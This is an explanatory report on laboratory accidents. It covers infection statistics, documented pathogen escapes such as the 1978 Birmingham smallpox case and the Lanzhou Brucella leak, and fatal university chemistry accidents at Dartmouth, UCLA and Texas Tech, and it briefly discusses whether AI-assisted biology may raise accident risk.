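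Laboratories reported 11 select agent infections between 2004 and 2010. If they reported every infection, and if 10,639 people, the number approved in 2010, worked with select agents for all seven years, the risk was about 1.5 infections per 10,000 worker-years (11 in 74,473).

If, for illustration, only half of the approved people handled the agents in a typical year and laboratories reported one infection in five, there would have been 55 infections in about 37,200 worker-years, or about 15 per 10,000. That is ten times the first estimate, with the same number of reported cases. The true rate could also be lower than the first estimate, because some of the 11 infected people may have worked in unregistered laboratories and so would not belong among the 10,639 approved people.

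### Causes, and what has changed

Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69 per cent of infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique, the wrong protective equipment or inadequate training. That figure includes suspected errors as well as identified ones, and 150 of the roughly 214 cases were *Salmonella* Typhimurium infections. Excluding that bacterium, procedural errors account for about 41 per cent of cases, and the cause is unknown or unstated for about 24 per cent. Nearly all of the infections attributed to spills were also of one type, *Salmonella enteritidis*. Needlesticks caused about 7 per cent of all infections but 9 of the 13 with vaccinia, a virus that is used in smallpox vaccine and that researchers often inject into animals.

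The Canadian reports give more detail because laboratories must follow up each incident with an account of its causes. Laboratories cited human factors, which include both momentary slips and deliberate shortcuts, in 62 per cent of the 2024 incidents. But the average incident had more than two causes. In 38 per cent, written procedures were missing, wrong or not followed correctly, and 28 per cent involved weak supervision, auditing or risk assessment. "Human error" often fairly describes the last step before an exposure, but a laboratory can't tell from that label whether to retrain the worker or rewrite the procedure.

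Tran and colleagues also read the incident descriptions. It was common for someone to open or examine a culture plate on an open bench without knowing that it held a dangerous organism. A safety cabinet would have contained any spray. The staff learned what they had been exposed to after identifying the bacterium. This may be why *Brucella* is still prominent decades after brucellosis topped Pike's list. It accounted for six of the Canadian exposures in 2024.

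Aerosol infections are harder to count than needlestick infections because ordinary techniques can release droplets too small to see, and a person can inhale a pathogen without noticing. Estimates from the older surveys attribute between 35 and 65 per cent of infections to aerosols, but these are largely inferences, since most of the infected people could not identify an accident. Blacksell and colleagues had no separate category for aerosols, so aerosol infections would mostly fall under procedural errors or unknown causes.

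Most of the Canadian cases involved experienced workers. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, examined nine infections and found that most of the infected people were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. In 2024, technicians made up three quarters of the exposed people, and they had a median of 8.5 years in laboratories. Technicians also do much of the hands-on work, so to tell whether they are more accident-prone than students, we would need to know how many hours each group spent at the bench.

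At least one cause of laboratory infection has become much less important. Microbiologists used to pipette by mouth, sucking liquid into a glass tube, and sometimes swallowed it. Blacksell and colleagues describe a 1941 study of 50 laboratory typhoid infections dating back to 1885, in which 16 of the 23 cases with a known route came from mouth pipetting. *Hazards of Mouth Pipetting*, by Phillips and Bailey, cites Pike's count of 34 such infections among 1,342 from 1930 to 1950, and a later paper by Pike and colleagues that attributed 10 of 641 infections to mouth pipetting, using cases from the world literature for 1951 to 1963. The typhoid cases are not a fair baseline, because people catch typhoid by swallowing the bacteria. However, mouth pipetting is not among the causes that Blacksell and colleagues list for this century.

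Sulkin and Pike found 1,342 infections in one country over about two decades by asking laboratories about them. Blacksell and colleagues found 309 worldwide over a similar length of time, but they could count only infections that had been made public. The share of cases that were fatal was similar, at 2.9 per cent in the first count and 2.6 per cent in the second. Better equipment and medicine have probably reduced the risk, but the two counts were made too differently to show by how much.

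### Could AI-assisted biology lead to more accidents?

In 2026, several organisations argued that AI could lead to more laboratory accidents. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, makes the case most fully in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*. It expects AI to increase the speed and volume of biological work and to let more people attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories without safety staff. Even if everyone means well, more work by less prepared people creates more opportunities for accidents. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse*, published in October 2026, also warns that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability as AI-enabled research expands.

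The surveys and official reports are good evidence that accidents persist. There is also some evidence that AI is changing what biologists attempt. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that a Stanford team used AI to design a synthetic virus. They also report that Anthropic found two cases of researchers trying to use its Claude model for gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. However, most of the warnings they describe concern deliberate misuse and weapons.

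GovAI writes only that AI "may" raise the total risk, and gives no figures showing that laboratories using AI have more accidents. The number of accidents depends on how much work people do and how often it goes wrong. If AI doubled the number of experiments and nothing else changed, we should expect twice as many accidents. If robots also took over half of the handling that exposes people, the number of exposures might not change. GovAI's concern about inexperienced newcomers is a reason to expect the accident rate to rise, but so far no measurements support it.

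Existing reporting systems would also have difficulty showing whether AI makes laboratory accidents more likely. When Canadian exposure reports rose after 2022, Tran and colleagues could not separate the effect of a return to normal work from that of better reporting. Canada had two active licences for do-it-yourself biology in 2024, and neither reported an exposure, so its data are of almost no use for studying the hobbyists GovAI worries about. GovAI proposes a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, building on systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program. To show whether AI raises the accident rate, the registry would also have to record how many experiments people carry out with and without AI.

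## Which pathogens have escaped from laboratories into the community?

An escape is the release of a pathogen from a laboratory into the community or the environment. Most laboratory infections do not spread beyond the infected worker, so there are far fewer recorded escapes than infections. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Investigators have closely examined only a few of them, including escapes of smallpox, SARS, foot-and-mouth disease and *Brucella*.

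### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case of smallpox. One doctor mistook her rash for a drug reaction, and she did not reach hospital until another doctor referred her on 24 August. The hospital sent samples to the region's smallpox diagnostic laboratory, which was in the medical school, on the floor below Parker's studio. Its head, the virologist Henry Bedson, saw the virus under an electron microscope that evening. Bedson took his own life in early September, and Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Health officials quickly traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's contacts, and nobody else is known to have caught the disease.

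The government appointed a team under the microbiologist R. A. Shooter to investigate. The team found that the virus from both women was indistinguishable from Abid, a strain the laboratory had received in May and was growing in late July, about when Parker must have been infected (Shooter, 1980, *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*). There was therefore little doubt that the virus came from the laboratory, but it was harder to explain how it had reached Parker, who, as far as anyone knew, had never entered the laboratory.

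The safety rules required staff to handle open smallpox samples in a safety cabinet inside a small locked room. The cabinet's fan was supposed to keep air flowing into the room. Tests after the outbreak showed that the cabinet worked and that air flowed inwards while the door was shut. When the door was open, air moved out into the larger room next to it. Staff often opened the door to reach the incubators, the freezer and one of the centrifuges in the larger room, and they went back and forth in the same gloves and gowns. They also sucked fluid off infected dishes on the open bench, sometimes 90 dishes in a session, because the cabinet was too small.

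Shooter's team released a tracer in the laboratory and detected it in a room directly above, connected to it by a service duct with ill-fitting panels. Parker used the telephone in that room several times a day. On 25 July, when the laboratory was working with Abid, she used it to place an unusually large number of orders. The team thought the duct was the most probable route because it could explain why only Parker was infected. But they could not rule out transmission by a colleague who visited the laboratory most days, did not wash their hands on leaving and had consulted Parker that same week.

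The university rejected much of the report. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university, and the magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. Shooter's team had acknowledged knowing of no proven case of airborne infection from laboratory cultures. Their best precedent was a case in a German hospital, where a smallpox patient on the ground floor infected people on the floors above, but a patient may give off far more virus than a culture dish. Critics also say that engineers damaged the duct seals when they fumigated the building after the outbreak, which would make the tracer tests a poor guide to conditions in July.

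The microbiologist Mark Pallen later proposed a simpler explanation, which does not require the virus to have travelled through a duct. Mortimer (2018), in a review of Pallen's book, writes that Parker may have gone into one of the pox laboratories herself, as the first person infected in a London smallpox escape had done in 1973. But this theory rests on what one observer implied forty years later, and nobody offered evidence of such a visit at the time. Shooter's team found no sign of one, though a staff member told them the laboratory had once been left unlocked and empty. The route by which the virus reached Parker remains unknown.

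The investigation was more conclusive about how the laboratory had been allowed to work this way. In 1976 the government's expert advisers approved the laboratory even though it had no airlock, shower or changing room. They relied partly on Bedson's reputation and personal supervision, and they asked for a new application if the work changed significantly. By March 1977 the laboratory was doing about three times as much smallpox work. After May 1978 the pace may have increased as much as tenfold, because the team had to finish before the laboratory gave up the virus at the end of the year. Bedson was busy with teaching and administration and did very little supervision. Nobody reconsidered the containment arrangements. WHO inspectors criticised the laboratory in May 1978 but let it continue until the end of the year.

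In February 1966 a photographer working in the same studio had caught a milder form of smallpox, probably the first case in an outbreak that infected 73 people and killed nobody. Doctors did not identify the disease until April. Smallpox was still common abroad, so people assumed that a traveller had brought it in. Two outside experts inspected the laboratory at the department head's invitation and were satisfied with its precautions, but the university held no formal inquiry. Shooter's team thought the laboratory was the likely source.

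### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003 and 2004

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that spread internationally in 2003. After the epidemic ended, six researchers in three cities caught the virus in laboratories that had kept it.

In August 2003 a graduate student in Singapore caught SARS although he was working on West Nile virus. His laboratory was set up to study diseases carried by insects, but during the epidemic it had agreed to grow live SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic kits, according to the Singapore Ministry of the Environment's *ENV/NEA Statement on Report of the Review Panel on New SARS Case*. An expert panel concluded that SARS virus had contaminated his West Nile samples. CDC's influenza team made a similar mistake with bird flu viruses in 2014.

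The panel also blamed insufficient training. China Daily (2003) reported that the student tested positive nearly two weeks after falling ill, but WHO (2003) described the detection as swift. He had been in contact with 84 people at home, at work, in hospital and elsewhere, and none of them fell ill.

In the Taipei case, a military scientist found a leaking waste bag in a BSL-4 laboratory in December 2003. He was in a hurry to travel to a conference, so he cleaned it up without proper disinfection or protective equipment, then flew to Singapore. Dhawan and colleagues report that WHO investigators found poor records, shifts of 12 to 14 hours and no procedure for reporting incidents. Officials quarantined at least 74 people, and the review mentions no infections among them.

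The SARS escape in Beijing did spread to other people. CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reports that a 26-year-old student fell ill in late March 2004, two weeks after she started work at the National Institute of Virology. She travelled home by train, and her mother, who nursed her, caught SARS and died. A hospital nurse also caught it from the student and passed it to five other people. A second researcher at the institute, apparently infected separately, fell ill in mid-April. The authorities reported the outbreak on 22 April, about four weeks after the student fell ill, and closed the institute the next day, according to ES Magazine's *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Contained, But Biosafety Concerns Remain*.

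The student had not worked with live SARS virus. WHO's investigators found that scientists had inactivated virus at BSL-3 and then used it several times in the general laboratory while the infected staff were there. Infection Control Today reported that the investigators recommended further work to verify the inactivation method and did not exclude other explanations. The evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that the institute relied on an unproven inactivation method, as CDC did with anthrax ten years later.

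In May 2004, antibody tests identified two more students at the institute who had caught SARS in February, raising the total from the nine cases WHO had announced to eleven. Both students had been in hospital in February, and Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the institute may have known about their infections and not disclosed them. If the institute had investigated then, it might have prevented the March infection that led to the mother's death.

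### Foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright, 2007

On 3 August 2007 the United Kingdom reported foot-and-mouth disease on a cattle farm in Surrey, after six years without it. The disease rarely affects people, but it spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. The virus was a strain first isolated in 1967 that no longer circulated anywhere. The Pirbright campus, which the Institute for Animal Health shared with the vaccine maker Merial, was the only site in the country with permission to keep the virus. Merial grew this strain in volumes of about 10,000 litres, while the institute used tiny amounts.

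Investigators traced the escape to a damaged pipe that carried partly treated waste from Merial's factory to the institute's treatment plant. The waste leaked into the ground, flooding spread contaminated mud, and construction vehicles carried it off the site on their tyres. People on the site had long known about the damaged pipework, but nobody had repaired it. Merial produced the waste and the institute treated it, so neither was clearly responsible for everything in between. Each has blamed the other, and the exact origin of the leak is still uncertain.

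Genetic analysis dated the escape to between 13 and 26 July, so the virus had been out for one to three weeks before anyone noticed. The authorities then declared the outbreak over too early and lifted the restrictions on moving livestock. They had missed an infected farm that linked the first cluster of cases to a second, which appeared in September. In all, the virus infected 278 animals at eight sites. Farmers had to cull 1,578 animals, and losses were estimated at £200 million.

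### *Brucella* from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, 2019

In the summer of 2019 a state-owned factory in Lanzhou, in north-west China, used out-of-date disinfectant while making a brucellosis vaccine for animals. Bacteria survived in the waste gas from its fermentation tanks, and the wind carried them over the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute and nearby neighbourhoods. Nobody recognised what had happened until November, when people at the institute tested positive. By the end of November 2020, health officials had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 infections, about 15 per cent. They reported no deaths, but they published so little clinical information that it is hard to know how many people became seriously ill.

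The factory lost its manufacturing licence. It kept much larger quantities of bacteria than a research laboratory would, so the outbreak is better evidence of the danger of growing pathogens in bulk than of the risks of ordinary research. Dhawan and colleagues call it the largest laboratory outbreak on record, ahead of the 1977 influenza. That can be true only if we count confirmed cases, because the influenza spread around the world. The same province had a smaller warning in 2017, when 51 animal disease-control workers tested positive for a different vaccine strain.

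### Cases that are disputed or different in kind

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where it was being produced in bulk for weapons. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours without a replacement. Soviet figures give 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the death toll at about 105. Most of the victims lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant, but animals fell ill as far as 60 kilometres away. Officials blamed contaminated meat and falsified medical records, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later. The source is no longer in serious dispute, but nobody can establish the true number of deaths because records are missing. Such a secretive plant is also a poor model for a university laboratory.

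It is less certain that the 1977 influenza escaped from a laboratory. An H1N1 strain appeared in north-east China in May, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world, mainly infecting people under 21, who had not been exposed to H1N1 before. It was closely related to strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass between people, so a virus that had barely changed in 27 years had almost certainly been kept frozen. Dhawan and colleagues state as fact that a laboratory released it by accident.

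The evidence for a laboratory accident also fits a failed vaccine trial. Many samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a property that scientists select for when they make weakened live vaccines. Interest in influenza vaccines had also risen after an outbreak at a US Army base in 1976. If researchers gave people a vaccine that was not weak enough, the virus reached the public through a deliberate injection or spray, and no containment barrier failed. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident, and nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial. Storage in a freezer best explains the age of the virus, but the genetic evidence doesn't show how the virus got out.

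A 1995 epidemic in Venezuela and Colombia is a reason for caution about this kind of genetic argument. Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a virus that mosquitoes carry between horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. The strain matched one isolated in 1963 that a local laboratory used in diagnostic materials, which had previously been found to contain live virus. Many investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped. Between 2000 and 2003, however, almost the same strain caused outbreaks far from any laboratory that worked with it, again with very little genetic change. The researchers who had suggested an escape then reconsidered, because the virus might persist in nature without changing much. Nobody has found a natural mechanism for this, so it is still unclear whether the 1995 virus escaped.

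The origin of COVID-19 was also unresolved in 2026. WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens thinks the evidence best supports a natural spillover from animals, but it cannot rule out a laboratory-related incident because it has not received all the information it requested. Nobody has identified an intermediate animal host, and samples from the Wuhan market cannot show whether infected animals or infected people brought the virus there.

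### Why the escapes went unnoticed, and why some spread

In several of these cases, staff relied on a barrier they had not tested under the conditions in which they used it. The Birmingham laboratory's airflow worked only with the door closed, and in Beijing nobody had verified the treatment that was supposed to kill the SARS virus. But people at Pirbright already knew about the damaged pipes, and people at Sverdlovsk knew about the clogged filters. More testing would have helped in Birmingham and Beijing, but at Pirbright someone needed the authority and money to repair the pipes.

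The laboratories were also bad at detecting escapes. A hospital recognised Parker's smallpox, a farm outbreak revealed the leak at Pirbright, and the Lanzhou infections were discovered at a neighbouring institute. By then, the pathogen had been outside the laboratory for at least a week in each case, and for about three months in Lanzhou.

Rare and extinct pathogens are overrepresented among known laboratory escapes because their release is easier to recognise. Doctors suspected a laboratory in 1978 because smallpox no longer existed anywhere else, and the Pirbright strain had disappeared from farms decades earlier. In 1966, when smallpox still circulated abroad, nearly everyone blamed travellers. If a laboratory released a strain of *Salmonella* or seasonal influenza that was already common, doctors would probably treat the patients as ordinary cases and never look for a laboratory. We therefore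 can't use the known escapes to estimate how often common pathogens get out.

How far an escape spread depended more on the pathogen than on the quality of the laboratory. Anthrax and *Brucella* hardly ever pass between people, so the wind and the amount released largely determined how many people they infected. SARS spreads mostly from patients who are visibly ill, which gave doctors a chance to isolate them. Of the four researchers infected at the same Beijing institute, three are not known to have infected anyone else, while the fourth started a chain of seven further cases. Influenza can spread before anyone notices it. However the 1977 strain was released, it had been circulating for about four months by the time the Soviet Union reported it to WHO that September.

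## How did university chemistry accidents kill and maim researchers?

Chemicals do not multiply or pass from person to person, so an accident in a chemistry laboratory mostly hurts whoever is at the bench. People usually notice it at once, which makes its causes easier to trace than those of an infection. But chemists have no better count of their accidents than microbiologists do. The Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone. Its *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* lists 120 university incidents on which the board had gathered preliminary information between 2001 and 2011. There was no national reporting system. Most of what we know about causes comes from a few cases in which someone died or was permanently injured and investigators then questioned everyone involved.

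### Dimethylmercury at Dartmouth, 1996

Karen Wetterhahn was a chemistry professor at Dartmouth College and a leading expert on how chromium damages cells. In 1996 she was studying how mercury binds to proteins, using a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which has to be calibrated against a standard sample. The usual standard for mercury compounds was dimethylmercury, a colourless liquid that evaporates easily and passes readily through skin.

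Wetterhahn knew that dimethylmercury was dangerous. According to Endicott's *The Trembling Edge Of Science* (1998), she and Kent Sugden, a postdoc in her group, read in the suppliers' safety sheets that even small doses could kill, and chose a solution of mercury chloride as a safer standard. Her first measurements were not what she expected. Either the mercury had not bound to the protein as she thought, or the substitute standard was wrong, so she ordered dimethylmercury to check. Sugden was nervous about it and stayed out of that part of the work. The check later showed that the safer standard had been accurate.

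On 14 August a colleague chilled the sealed vial in iced water to reduce the vapour, then snapped off its top. Wetterhahn wore goggles, a lab coat and disposable latex gloves, and worked in a fume hood, a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away from the user. As she moved the liquid with a pipette, a drop or two fell on her left glove. She finished the transfer, labelled the containers, took off the gloves and washed her hands.

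She had no symptoms for about five months, then began walking into walls and slurring her speech. Doctors found 4,000 micrograms of mercury per litre in her blood, where people without unusual exposure have between 1 and 8. She remembered the spill only when they told her she had mercury poisoning, according to OSHA's warning bulletin *Dimethylmercury* (1998). She fell into a coma three weeks after the symptoms became serious and died in June 1997. OSHA reported that analysis of her hair showed her mercury level had peaked 54 days after the spill, roughly three months before she felt ill, and then declined slowly. A blood test in the first weeks would have revealed the poisoning, but she did not know she had been exposed.

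The safety sheets were no help in choosing gloves. One supplier recommended rubber, the manufacturer recommended neoprene, and a third company recommended "chemically impervious gloves", which do not exist because every glove eventually lets some chemicals through. Nobody had tested any glove against dimethylmercury. After Wetterhahn's diagnosis, Dartmouth sent the seven types of disposable glove in her laboratory to a testing company, which found that the liquid went through latex in 15 seconds or less. It went through neoprene almost as fast, so following the manufacturer's advice would not have saved her. Only a laminate of several plastic layers kept the liquid out for more than four hours. Her colleagues published the results in a letter to Chemical & Engineering News (1997) and urged other laboratories to consider a safer standard.

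OSHA put a severely toxic dose at less than a tenth of a millilitre, or about two drops. Two English chemists had died from the fumes in 1865, and a Czech chemist had died in the early 1970s while making a large quantity, but about a hundred laboratories had since used the compound without any known harm. John Winn, who chaired the department, said that none of its chemists would have felt in peril doing what she did, though Sugden had read the same sheets and declined. He was cautious because of the toxicity figures, and neither he nor anyone else knew that the gloves would fail.

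OSHA cited Dartmouth after Wetterhahn's death, alleging among other things that the college had given too little training on the limits of safety gloves (*OSHA Nails College for Dimethyl Mercury Death*, Cal-OSHA Reporter, 1997). Better training might have prompted Wetterhahn to ask how long latex would last, but nobody had yet run the test that would have answered her. OSHA also advised employers more generally not to assume that "highly placed or very well qualified researchers" know enough about safety. Wetterhahn was an expert in the toxicity of metals but did not know how well her gloves would protect her.

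### Tert-butyllithium at UCLA, 2008

Sheharbano Sangji, known as Sheri, graduated in chemistry in May 2008. In October, at 22, she took a job as a research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), while applying to law schools. Her supervisor was Patrick Harran, an organic chemist who had joined the university that July. In her first week he assigned her a reaction that uses tert-butyllithium. This reagent is pyrophoric, meaning it catches fire on contact with air. UCLA bought it dissolved in pentane, which is also extremely flammable.

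Chemists therefore keep tert-butyllithium under nitrogen or another unreactive gas and move it between sealed containers with a syringe or a cannula, a thin tube with a needle at each end. Sigma-Aldrich, which made the reagent, published a bulletin on both methods. With a syringe, the user should clamp the bottle upright and insert a needle one to two feet long. Nitrogen pressure in the bottle should then push the liquid up into the syringe, because pulling the plunger by hand can let in air.

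Baudendistel (2009), in *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report*, reconstructed the accident for a criminal inquiry by Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator. On 29 December Sangji was repeating the October reaction at three times the scale. She needed about 160 millilitres of the reagent and planned to draw it in three portions of 53 millilitres with a 60-millilitre plastic syringe. Her two-inch needle could not reach the liquid in an upright, clamped bottle, so she had to tilt the bottle or lay it on its side, holding it with one hand and pulling the plunger with the other.

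When a 60-millilitre syringe holds 53 millilitres, its plunger is close to the open end of the barrel and easy to pull out. Chemists' usual rule is to choose a syringe at least twice the size of the transfer. Moisture also reacts with tert-butyllithium to form solids that make the plunger stick, so the user pulls harder, which is one reason to use a syringe only once. Baudendistel thought that Sangji was probably reusing hers, which was common in the laboratory. The plastic stop that keeps the plunger in place could resist only about ten pounds of force.

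The plunger came out, and the liquid ignited on her hands and torso and set fire to her synthetic sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat. She ran towards the exit, away from the emergency shower. A postdoc in the same room tried to smother the flames with his lab coat, which also burned, and then poured water over her from a sink. She had burns over about 43 per cent of her body and died 18 days later, aged 23.

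Harran said Paul Hurley, an experienced postdoc, had trained Sangji. Hurley told investigators that he might have given her general guidance but could not remember any formal training. He did not think he had ever read the manufacturer's bulletin, and several of his own techniques contradicted it. Sangji used many of the same techniques, so Baudendistel inferred that Hurley had taught her something. Harran first said his group followed the bulletin, but later called it a general reference and described the knowledge passed from one generation of researchers to the next as "lore." He had not checked what Hurley taught Sangji or discussed the reagent's hazards with her.

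UCLA gave a very different account. Kevin Reed, its vice chancellor for legal affairs, said Sangji was well trained, had already done the experiment safely and chose not to use the available protective gear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant*. Harran's lawyer said the state's report contained numerous misstatements. Harran had called her an experienced chemist and published researcher, and told a university fire marshal he thought she had done the procedure three times. Her notebook recorded one earlier run, at a third of the scale. Her undergraduate adviser and her previous employer said she had never handled pyrophoric reagents with them. At that company, a senior chemist had supervised all her experiments because she had so little laboratory experience.

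UCLA was right that she was a trained chemist and that the October reaction had gone well. The state's evidence that nobody had taught her the recommended way to move this reagent is much stronger, because it comes from the person who supposedly trained her. Baudendistel was building a criminal case and his language is severe, but the main facts about her training do not depend on his judgement. The university accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory in the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement* of 2012, but only for the purposes of that agreement. The agreement ended the case against the university but not the one against Harran.

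On 30 October, two months before the fire, a university safety inspector found people in Harran's laboratories working without lab coats, gloves or eye protection. The Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire* reported that the inspection found more than two dozen deficiencies, and that a safety official let the reinspection wait until the group had moved to another floor. Sangji was at work on the day of the inspection. Baudendistel found no record that anyone had ever issued her a coat, though he could not prove that nobody had.

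The safety office knew people in almost all of UCLA's laboratories worked without lab coats, and it regarded this as "part of the culture". Its former manager of chemical safety said "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did". Harran said he always reminded people to wear coats, but members of his group said he knew they didn't and didn't enforce any rule. In November 2007, a graduate student in another laboratory, also without a coat, spilled burning alcohol on himself and needed surgery on his hands. A week before Sangji's accident, a reaction exploded in the face of another student, who was wearing neither a coat nor proper eye protection.

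It is less certain that an ordinary coat would have saved her. The manufacturer's scientist told Baudendistel that a fire-resistant coat was the minimum for this reagent, while Harran thought cotton was enough. A cotton coat might have kept some of the liquid off her sweater. A longer needle and a larger glass syringe would have made the spill less likely.

### A hundred times the limit at Texas Tech, 2010

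At Texas Tech University, two principal investigators (PIs) were making new explosive compounds for a programme, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, to improve explosives detection. The PIs set a limit of 100 milligrams on the amount anyone should make. They told some of their students and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones. None of the students whom the Chemical Safety Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 or 300 milligrams.

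The compound in the accident, a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate, contained both a fuel (hydrazine) and a source of oxygen (perchlorate), so a knock or friction could set it off. A fifth-year graduate student was making it with a first-year student he was mentoring. The fifth-year student had joined the project about a year earlier with no experience of explosives, and had prepared only by reading the literature on similar compounds.

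The students wanted to measure how the compound responded to heat and to blows from a falling weight. Each blow used 15 to 20 milligrams, so five blows could use up a whole batch made under the official limit. They had been making batches of 50 to 300 milligrams and worried that these might differ, so they decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams for all the tests. That was about a hundred times the limit, although nobody knows the exact amount because they never weighed it. They did not ask the PIs first, and no rule required them to.

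The students had found that small amounts of the compound did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a solvent, and they assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way. On 7 January 2010 the older student put about half of the larger batch in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. When he finished, he took off his goggles and walked away. He came back without them to stir the compound "one more time", and it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye.

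Under US Navy guidelines, 500 milligrams can injure a person but not permanently. If the mortar held about 5 grams, it held ten times that amount. After the accident, the Texas Tech PIs settled on a limit of 50 milligrams.

The board found that Texas Tech had modelled its chemical hygiene plan on the OSHA laboratory standard, which mainly concerns poisons, irritants and substances that cause cancer. The plan required written procedures for work with cancer-causing chemicals but not for work with explosives. The PIs knew about the plan but had not read all of it. The research contracts required advance committee approval for experiments on people, animals and recombinant DNA, but not for the students' work with explosives.

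The same research groups had received two warnings about three years earlier. In the first, a reaction began giving off nitrogen with loud bangs. A student took it out of its ice bath on a colleague's advice, the banging got worse, and she ran away. The groups concluded that a student should stay to tell emergency responders what had happened. The board thought they should also have noticed that nobody had assessed the hazard beforehand and that the student had asked another student for help instead of a PI.

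In the second, a student confused units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The mistake came out at a group meeting when the PI asked how much there was, and he immediately divided it into smaller, less dangerous amounts. Nobody reported it outside the groups. The student injured in 2010 had watched this happen. The board suggested that a written warning about larger batches, repeated to each new student, might have made the 2010 accident less likely. The injured student's case shows that seeing a near miss is not enough to prevent an accident. He may have taken it as a warning about mixing up units, whereas he made his own 10 grams intentionally.

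University inspectors frequently found safety violations in the chemistry department's 118 laboratories that often went uncorrected. The safety office told the PI and the head of department about violations but could not close a laboratory. It reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over the professors' research. Most graduate students had seen only a 1991 safety video made for undergraduates, but the board thought that even the university's general safety course would probably not have prevented the explosion.

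### Explosions in Hawaii and Beijing

In March 2016 Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoc at the University of Hawaii, lost an arm when a tank of compressed hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded beside her. The gas was food for bacteria in a biofuels project. Hydrogen and oxygen need only a spark to react violently, and the outside investigators thought static electricity had probably supplied it. The day before, a similar mixture had ignited with a cracking sound in a much smaller tank, which contained the blast. She told her supervisor about it, and the work continued.

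On 26 December 2018, three graduate students at Beijing Jiaotong University died in an explosion while working on a treatment for the liquid that seeps out of landfill. They were mixing magnesium powder with phosphoric acid, which produces hydrogen. Beijing's official inquiry concluded that sparks from moving metal parts in the mixer had ignited the hydrogen, and that the blast raised and ignited a cloud of magnesium dust. The inquiry also found that the project's magnesium had been bought and stored in breach of the rules.

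### What the inquiries had in common

In every one of these laboratories, somebody already knew that the material was dangerous. Dimethylmercury came with a warning that small doses could kill, and the reactions in Hawaii and Beijing used or produced hydrogen, whose hazards chemists learn about early. But in the Dartmouth case, nobody anywhere knew the most important fact. At UCLA the necessary information was in a manufacturer's bulletin, and at Texas Tech the PIs knew it, but in both cases it didn't reach the person doing the experiment.

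The rules differed more from case to case. Wetterhahn followed the accepted precautions, but they were wrong. Even a stricter inspector would have passed her laboratory, because she was wearing gloves that one of the safety sheets recommended. UCLA required protective clothing and had recorded that Harran's group wasn't wearing it, but nobody made sure they started. The Texas Tech limit was sensible, but only the people who set it seem to have understood that it was a limit. The Beijing project broke rules on buying and storing magnesium.

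Closer supervision would probably have helped Sangji and the Texas Tech student. Both scaled up a reaction that had gone well before, without a senior chemist checking the new amount. A short conversation about 53 millilitres in a 60-millilitre syringe, or about 10 grams of an explosive, could have stopped either experiment. But a supervisor who shares the laboratory's habits may not notice all of them. Harran told investigators that a 50-millilitre transfer with that syringe was "pushing it", but he accepted pulling the plunger by hand, which the manufacturer warned against. Wetterhahn was the senior scientist, so closer supervision would not have protected her, though a colleague who asked whether she needed dimethylmercury might have.

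These inquiries are better at explaining how an accident happened than at showing how unusual the laboratory was. After a death, investigators nearly always find missing records and broken rules, but they rarely examine similar laboratories where nothing went wrong. At UCLA, the safety office's own account suggests that researchers in almost every laboratory worked without coats, as Harran's group did. If so, the missing coat does not explain why the fire happened in Harran's laboratory, though it may help to explain why the fire was fatal.

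## What changed in university laboratories after the accidents?

The first penalty for Sheri Sangji's death came in May 2009, when Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875 for four violations. The Los Angeles Times reported that one was the university's failure to fix problems its inspector had found in Harran's laboratory before the fire. UCLA did not appeal, and according to the Daily Bruin (2009) it had by then bought flame-resistant coats and updated its written procedures for dangerous compounds. The criminal case took another nine years to end.

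### The prosecution of Patrick Harran

Cal/OSHA refers a case to prosecutors when it believes it has evidence of gross misconduct by an employer. In December 2009 Baudendistel recommended charging Harran and UCLA with involuntary manslaughter and felony breaches of the state labour code. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agency made 486 referrals between 2001 and 2011, mostly over deaths at work, and 174 led to criminal charges. So California prosecuted employers over deaths fairly often, but the case against Harran and UCLA is thought to be the first US criminal case over an accident in a university laboratory.

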